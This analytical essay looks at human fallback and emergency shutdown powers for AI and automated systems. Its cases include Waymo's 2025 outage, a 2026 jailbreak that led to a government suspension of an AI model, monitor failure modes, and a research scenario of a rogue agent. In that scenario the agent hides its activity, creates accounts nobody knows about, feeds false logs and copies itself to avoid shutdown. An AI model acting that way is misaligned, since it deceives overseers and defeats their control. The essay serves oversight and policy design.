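FirstEnergy's operators might have handled the problem if they had seen it. Remote staff at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, saw their problem but could not keep up with it.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's cars can cross at dark traffic lights unaided, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm first. Waymo introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked during smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed at more than 7,000 dark lights that day.

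Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first five hours brought little trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the 11 hours, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to collect or move the rest. The count includes some stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights.

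The city's emergency services, like the cars, had difficulty reaching Waymo. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency workers 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the police, fire and emergency departments. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. These figures come from a party that wants tighter rules, but they rest on dispatch records, and Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March. The city also described an earlier warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without an effective response.

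As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). The number on duty during the power cut may have been different. Only a response team based in the United States could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

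By a rough calculation, the total amount of work was probably not the problem. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, the checks would have taken 117 hours of work, or less than two hours for each of 70 people. But the requests came in a rush, the same staff were serving Waymo's cars in other cities, and a car standing in an intersection can't wait an hour. A team with enough capacity for the whole day can therefore still fail during the busiest hour.

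Most of Waymo's remedies reduce how often its cars request help. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they need to check with staff less often. An automatic alert also goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Reducing requests is sensible, but it means that cars make more crossings no person has checked. Waymo also told the March hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and now sorts problems by priority. It declined to say when it would add capacity, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The city wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of each fleet, and joint exercises to test them, because an earthquake would be a much harder test than a substation fire.

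### How many people would it take?

A fallback operator for AI would face the same problem. Suppose companies have delegated 10,000 processes, such as payrolls, stock orders and claims queues, and each needs a person for half an hour once every 1,000 hours. That makes ten requests and five hours of work every hour, enough to keep five people busy on average.

If a team always has ten people on duty and requests arrive independently, the standard formula for call-centre queues gives about a 4% chance that everyone will be busy when a request arrives. Requests that have to wait do so for about six minutes on average. Anyone judging the team by its ordinary record would conclude that it was overstaffed.

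Now suppose one fault hits 2,000 of the processes at once. The time needed to deal with them is

T = N × f × h / S,

where N is the number of processes, f the share that the fault hits, h the handling time for each and S the size of the team. That is 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1,000 hours of work, which takes ten people 100 hours, or just over four days without a break in cover. The table varies the share and the handling time for the same team of ten.

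| Share of processes hit | 6 minutes each | 30 minutes each | 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (100) | 1 hour | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| 5% (500) | 5 hours | 25 hours | 100 hours |
| 20% (2,000) | 20 hours | 100 hours | 400 hours |
| 50% (5,000) | 50 hours | 250 hours | 1,000 hours |

These times are optimistic because they assume the team drops everything else. The other 8,000 processes still need four people on average, which leaves six for the fault and increases the 100 hours to 167, about a week. Each case may also take longer than usual to handle when nobody has seen the fault before, although handling times should fall as the staff learn.

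Hiring enough people to be safe is very expensive. Clearing the 2,000 processes in four hours would take 250 people, fifty times the number who are busy on an average day. No company would keep that many people on staff unless it were forced to, and a public authority would have trouble defending the cost after a few years without an emergency.

Dealing with urgent processes first is a cheaper way to shrink the problem. If one affected process in 20 is urgent, the team can deal with those 100 in five hours, provided it can tell which they are. Reducing the share of processes that one fault can hit matters just as much. If the 2,000 processes were split evenly across four unrelated models instead of running on one, a fault in one model would hit 500 of them and the team would need 25 hours. There would probably be more faults in total, since each of the four models can go wrong, but ten people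 could deal with each fault in about a day.

A single action that fixes every case saves the most work. The formula applies only to work that people must do case by case. In Ohio, one cut in demand might have been enough. In the insurance example, the developer could restore the earlier model for every customer at once, with about the same effort for 20 companies as for 2,000.

The mistakes that the agents made before anyone noticed still have to be corrected. Suppose the agents at one insurer wrongly refuse 300 claims a day. After ten days there are 3,000 refusals to reconsider, which takes the 25 assessors three working days if each reviews 40 a day. If the insurer had noticed on the first day, the assessors would have needed about a third of a day. Early detection therefore reduces the number of people needed afterwards, and usually costs less than employing them.

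### Approving more than anyone can check

One way to notice problems early is to have a person approve each decision before it takes effect. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that this stops working when decisions come faster than people can check them. Their main example is software development, where AI agents write changes to a program, automated tests check them, and a human reviewer approves each one before it goes live.

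They call the rate at which decisions need approval G, and the rate at which a person can meaningfully check them H. If G is no higher than H, the reviewer can read and understand each change. As G rises above H, the reviewer has less time for each. Past some threshold, they argue, checking stops playing any part in the decision, and the reviewer approves whatever has passed the automated tests. An approval after an hour's study leaves the same record as an approval after a glance.

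A responsibility vacuum, in their definition, exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. This can happen without anyone being lazy or breaking a rule. At the insurer, the agents decide 1,250 claims an hour (G) and an assessor can check five (H), so G is 250 times H.

Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated checks makes this worse, because reading green ticks is quicker than reading the change itself. A busy reviewer looks at the ticks and over time loses the habit of checking anything else. Similarly, operators in Ohio gave more weight to a broken alarm's silence than to a neighbour's phone call. But Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual, and they neither measured reviewers nor specified the threshold. They also accept that automated tests catch real errors, so an organisation could reasonably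 prefer better software that its reviewers understand less well.

They see three options, each with a drawback. An organisation can slow the agents down to a pace that people can check, but it then loses much of the benefit of using them. It can make someone responsible for whole batches of decisions or for the system's overall results. Or it can let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation, which would need legal rules that mostly don't exist yet.

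For insurance claims, making someone responsible for batches looks much the best, because a person can learn a lot about 10,000 decisions by checking a few of them. If 300 of the day's claims are wrong refusals, a random sample of 100 has a

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

chance of containing at least one. Checking 100 claims takes two and a half assessors a day, a tenth of the staff that the insurer has kept. So the insurer can probably learn of this fault within a day or two even though G is 250 times H.

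The method has limits. If the agents wrongly refuse only three claims a day, the same sample has about a 3% chance of including one, and those three patients may be the ones in most danger. The assessor also has to recognise a wrong refusal, and a single one could look like an ordinary mistake. Sampling after the event is also no use if the decision can't be undone, as when an agent has sent a large payment to a fraudster. Romanchuk and Bondar limit their argument to irreversible or costly decisions, and for those, slowing the agents down may be worthwhile. The insurer could let agents pay small claims on their own and hold the few very large ones for a person.

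### Letting AI do the watching

A more ambitious reply is that AI can help people check more in the same time. A monitoring tool could read every refusal, compare each group of drugs with last month, and give the head of operations a short list of oddities with supporting evidence. Grid operators have long depended on automated monitoring, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force accepted that no human could follow everything on a power system at once. Without such tools, a fallback operator for thousands of processes would probably learn of most faults from complaints.

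A tool that raises too many alarms uses up the time it was meant to save. Suppose it checks each of the 10,000 processes once an hour and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. That is ten false alarms an hour, as many as the genuine requests. If each takes half an hour to investigate, the average workload doubles from five people to ten, which is the whole team, and the queue will keep growing. If staff dismiss each false alarm in six minutes, the false alarms add only one person's work. But hurried checks can miss real problems, as happened when FirstEnergy's operators dismissed a true report.

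A tool that goes silent is more dangerous, because the staff may take the silence as good news. Romanchuk and Bondar's point about green ticks also applies to monitors: the better a monitor usually performs, the less reason anyone has to check the claims directly. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may also share their blind spots. Its alerts can also come too late. OpenAI's internal tool raised its alert six days after the July 2026 break-in had ended.

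NERC's rule that a monitor must watch the alarm processor is a good start, but it deals with an alarm that has stopped. An AI monitor could keep running and produce fluent daily summaries while missing the fault that matters. The insurer could test for this by adding a few invented, wrongly refused claims to each day's work. If the monitor failed to flag them, the staff would know within a day that something was wrong with it. The test would cost very little, and the insurer could run it without understanding how the monitor works.

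Staff also need practice working without the tool. The investigators found that FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job and had no simulator training for emergencies, so they had never rehearsed running the grid without their usual alarms. A claims team that has read AI summaries for three years may no longer know which raw figures to check.

Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of. To catch other mistakes, an operator depends on outsiders who notice something odd, such as a pharmacist whose customers are all missing the same tablets. FirstEnergy had accurate outside reports more than an hour before its operators believed them. A fallback operator should therefore have a standing instruction to check the raw data before dismissing any outside report that contradicts its screens.

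## Is emergency authority used, and used well?

An operator who checks the raw data and finds a real fault still has to act on it. Officials may wait too long, or give an order that nobody can carry out. They may also act quickly on thin evidence, or for reasons of their own. Critics saw this danger in June 2026, when the US government first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

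### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted organisations could use it to defend their own and others' systems.

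Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the next 24 hours as a scramble. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

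The order did not restrict American users, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Within hours the company had switched off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had described the evidence only verbally. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. By Sacks's account, a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, and he presented the order as a reluctant last resort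 against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor, known weaknesses, and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It thought that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so a rule of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The Amazon report also demonstrated how to exploit one weakness. Anthropic later tested at least eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit.

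These tests came from the company with the most to gain from them, and the government has not published its own evidence. But the dispute should have been easy to settle, because anyone with the Amazon report could have tried the same requests on the other models. If Anthropic was right, the order took no capability away from attackers, who could have used GPT-5.5 instead.

### A power without a standard

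Lutnick's department used an "is informed" letter, which lets officials tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence, without the public comment period that new export rules normally go through. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But it covered foreigners from every country and didn't explain what the military use was. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

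It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer in Toronto receives an answer, but the model stays on a server in the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to their home country. However, the department said in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best argument that remote use is an export is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

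Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal basis at least plausible. The model's weights, the numbers that make it up, clearly count as technology, and some of its answers might too if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. He is less sure about ordinary remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

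His main criticism is that the letter was "standardless". Export law sets out how officials impose a licence requirement, but not how serious a jailbreak must be before they withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people, or what the developer must do to restore access. Aviation rules, by contrast, limit a captain's emergency powers to what the emergency requires.

The order is easier to defend than its critics usually admit. Anthropic had argued that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who thought a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Only days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, though with protections against political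 favouritism. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks described, it would have been right to act within a day.

### Eighteen days without the models

The order gave customers no time to prepare. Many organisations with access to Mythos had been using it to find weaknesses in software before attackers did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). On 14 June, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from the people defending computer systems. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, went to court on 23 June and argued that losing access threatened its survival.

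Most customers had something to go back to. The order did not affect Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, or other companies' models. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and many must still have had their previous arrangements in place. An insurer could have moved its claims agents back to Opus 4.8 fairly quickly. Replacing a model that had been deciding claims for two years would have been much harder, especially if the developer had since retired its predecessor.

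On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and sends all blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

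The government got a safer product and a promise from Anthropic of earlier access to its future models. It is hard to know whether Anthropic would have built the filter as quickly without the order. By Sacks's account, the company had already refused to act. But the government could have required the filter, with a deadline, while the model stayed in use.

When the government lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that it had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). That explanation gives other developers little guidance on whether the government would respond to a jailbreak with a phone call or a shutdown.

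The episode is encouraging evidence that officials will act. The government acted within a day, and the company obeyed within hours. But the warning reached a cabinet secretary because a chief executive knew whom to call, and it concerned a company that the administration had already quarrelled with. The order was also easy to carry out, because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled or rented and knew exactly what to switch off. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had little desire to defy the government.

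### Six steps, and how each could fail

An order is much harder to carry out when the AI system has escaped its developer. In their Brown University study of rogue AI and electricity, Colgan and colleagues set out six steps people might take, from the most precise to the bluntest.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, using company | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
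| 2 | Disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force other companies to cut its network connections | Internet carriers, exchanges, data centre landlords | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
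| 6 | Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the machines running, or the system moves abroad |

Colgan and colleagues see signs that AI agents in tests may already be able to get past the first step, and agents have acquired and used accounts that their operators didn't know about, which defeats the second. The researchers also warn that the failures are connected. The earlier steps could fail because the developer won't act, can't act or has lost control of its own systems, or because people can't agree quickly enough that the situation is serious. A capable AI system could cause any of these by deceiving or threatening the people involved.

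In their example, a mid-sized security firm licenses a model, adapts it and runs it as an agent in rented data centre space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts money disguised as consulting fees. The developer has no control over the adapted version. The agent has created extra accounts in the firm's name, so nobody has a full list of its access, and it feeds the firm false logs that show nothing wrong. By the time anyone notices, the first three steps have failed.

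If the data centre refuses to act, officials could not lawfully cut its power in time. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for immediately disconnecting an industrial customer because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. The agent could copy itself elsewhere while officials waited for a court order.

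Existing emergency powers serve a different purpose. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Secretary of Energy let the grid coordinator PJM direct data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort when blackouts threaten. That reduces demand on the grid but keeps the computers running, so it would not stop a rogue agent. A 2025 Texas law comes closer because it lets the state's utility commission order large customers to reduce demand or disconnect (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). But the commission can do this only when the grid is under stress, so it could not use the power against a rogue agent at other times.

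The Texas law might also not cover the building where an escaped agent is running. It applies only to customers that use at least 75 megawatts, and an agent could probably run in a much smaller building, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

The June order suggests that companies sometimes obey first and argue about the law later, which is one possible reply to Colgan and colleagues. Their study accepts that officials would ignore legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. It focuses on the middle case, where an agent is doing serious damage but nobody is sure enough to break the rules. A utility manager who received a call about the security firm's agent might well ask for the order in writing and then ring a lawyer. The study also acknowledges that cutting the power would achieve nothing if the agent could move faster than officials could find it.

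Nobody has yet tried to cut off a rogue agent's electricity, so the study relies on a reading of the law. The best evidence on what happens when an operator orders power cuts comes from a winter storm.

### Texas, February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. On 15 February 2021, extreme cold was shutting down power stations while people turned up their heating. At 1:20 a.m. ERCOT ordered utilities to begin cutting off customers.

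Generators on a North American grid all turn in step, producing current at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz). When demand exceeds supply they slow down, and if they slow too far, equipment disconnects them to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. That night more power stations failed after the first cuts, and the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz for four minutes and 23 seconds, according to S&P Global (2021). If it had stayed that low for nine minutes, more generators would have disconnected automatically, and the whole grid could have collapsed. ERCOT ordered further cuts and the frequency recovered.

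The cuts eventually reached 20,000 megawatts, more than a quarter of the highest winter demand Texas had ever recorded. Together with smaller cuts in neighbouring regions, they totalled 23,418 megawatts, the largest deliberate power cut in US history, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by NERC and FERC, the federal energy regulator. ERCOT's order stayed in force for 70.5 hours.

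The cuts left more than 4.5 million people in Texas without power, some for as long as four days, in temperatures below freezing. At least 210 people died, most of them because of the outages. Some froze, and others died of carbon monoxide poisoning while trying to keep warm.

ERCOT was still right to order the cuts, because a collapse would have left almost the whole state without power, perhaps for weeks. The storm also caused some of the harm itself by bringing down power lines. But two things made the cuts worse than they had to be.

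Utilities had planned to rotate the cuts so that each neighbourhood would lose power only for a short time. But they had to cut so much demand, and could not cut power to hospitals or the circuits reserved for automatic cuts, so many had few other neighbourhoods to switch to and the same homes went without power for days.

The cuts also hit some of the gas wells and processing plants that supplied the power stations. ERCOT had not expected this, according to *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary from MMUA, an association of Minnesota utilities. Many gas companies' sites had never been identified as critical, so nobody knows how much of the shortage the cuts caused.

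An official shutting down an AI model could easily make the same mistake. The vendor's engineers might rely on that model to repair the insurers' agents, and pharmacies might use it to order heart drugs.

In Ohio in 2003, a much smaller cut than the one in Texas could have stopped a blackout, but nobody ordered it. In both places someone had the authority and a plan. The ERCOT operators in Texas could also see a single number falling towards a known limit, so they didn't have to argue about whether there was an emergency. The heart-drug fault has no such number unless somebody has set a limit on refusals beforehand.

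ERCOT's board voted to dismiss its chief executive, Bill Magness, about two weeks after the cuts, even though the grid operator had acted in time. The anger was partly about poor preparation, and that criticism was fair. This was the fourth cold spell in ten years to endanger the grid, and after the first, in 2011, investigators had recommended better protection against freezing. Still, his dismissal could make an official more reluctant to shut down an AI model in an emergency.

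### States of emergency and democracy

The remaining worry is that leaders will use emergency powers for their own ends. The broadest evidence concerns states of emergency, in which a government temporarily gains powers that normally belong to parliament or that the constitution otherwise forbids. About 90% of the world's constitutions provide for states of emergency, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*.

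Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. They combined records of declared emergencies with scores from V-Dem, a research project that rates how democratic countries are. After adjusting for factors such as economic development and inequality, they found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. For example, if a country's chance of starting to decline in a given year were 4% without an emergency, it would be 7% with one.

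The study can't show that the emergencies caused all of this. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a good reason to declare an emergency, and the crisis behind it, such as a war or an attempted coup, may damage democracy by itself. *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the study's first edition, covered the same countries and years but put the increase at 59%. Both editions found an increase, but its size evidently depends on choices in the analysis.

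V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* draws on this work to describe two common forms of abuse. Leaders take measures that go beyond what the crisis requires, or they keep their emergency powers after the crisis has passed. The brief's main example is Hungary, whose parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree from 30 March 2020 with no end date.

A power to switch off an AI model is much narrower than this and doesn't let a government postpone elections or jail journalists, so we can infer little about the AI Kill Switch Act from the 75% figure. But both forms of abuse can happen on a smaller scale. The June order arguably went too far by covering every foreigner in the world, although the government lifted it within three weeks.

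A better comparison for the second form is a US law from the 1930s that lets the Department of Energy order temporary measures when the electricity supply is in danger. In May 2025, the department used it to stop the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan from closing. Klass and Owen (2026) explain in *The President and the Power Grid* that the owner and the grid operators had already decided the plant was no longer needed. The owner had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices, and the plant lost more than $100 million within a few months. The order lasted 90 days, but the department renewed it that August and again in November.

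### Expiry, appeal and reporting

The Campbell case is the best evidence on expiry dates, and it shows that a deadline does little if the official who gave the order can also extend it. US presidents can likewise renew their national emergencies, which otherwise lapse after a year. The one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 40 years later.

Expiry works better when someone other than the person using the power has to agree to an extension. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late one evening in December 2024. The constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Members voted to demand this within about three hours, some having climbed the fence to get past the police, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn. A single case is weak evidence, and the outcome depended on brave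 legislators and on soldiers who held back, but it does support giving the decision to a body that doesn't answer to the person using the power, such as a court.

The evidence for appeals is more mixed, mainly because courts are slow. Legion sued 11 days after the June order, and the government lifted the controls a week later, so the case could have done little to shorten the shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would set a much faster timetable for reconsidering an order, but only the company that received the order could use it. In June, a customer was the first to sue, while Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate, which made sense for a company with a share sale ahead and federal contracts to protect. An appeal reserved for developers may go unused when it is most needed, so customers who can show serious harm should be able to appeal too.

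An appeal also shouldn't suspend the order. If an agent is breaking into hospitals, the shutdown has to come first and the argument afterwards.

Reporting can mean giving the company a written reason and the evidence along with the order, or it can mean informing legislators. The first is more useful. In June it would have let Anthropic and independent testers check over a weekend whether other models could do what Fable had done. Reports to legislators are a weaker protection. The Department of Energy published its Campbell orders, so critics and courts could see its reasons, and it renewed them anyway. But secrecy would have been worse, and reporting takes little effort. One bill described by Rep. Ted Lieu's office would give officials 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious AI incidents.

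Rasser's proposal combines several of these safeguards. A new agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim about a model and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish a written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Courts could review the result. The agency would also have milder options than a shutdown, such as requiring a patch and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak.

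On that timetable, officials could have known by the evening of Monday 15 June whether the Amazon report described anything new. The check itself would be difficult, because Rasser reports that the federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has only about 30 staff, though it has carried out more than 40 evaluations. He thinks it could manage a 72-hour check if it had tested the model before release. That seems right for a jailbreak but optimistic for a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

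Three days is also too long to wait when an agent has escaped, so the official needs the power to immediately take the narrowest step that would work, with the 72-hour check starting at the same moment. The Texas evidence suggests adding a duty to act once a measurable limit has been crossed, and legal protection for officials who follow the rules in good faith. Without both, safeguards against abuse could make a nervous official even slower, because each one gives them another reason to wait.
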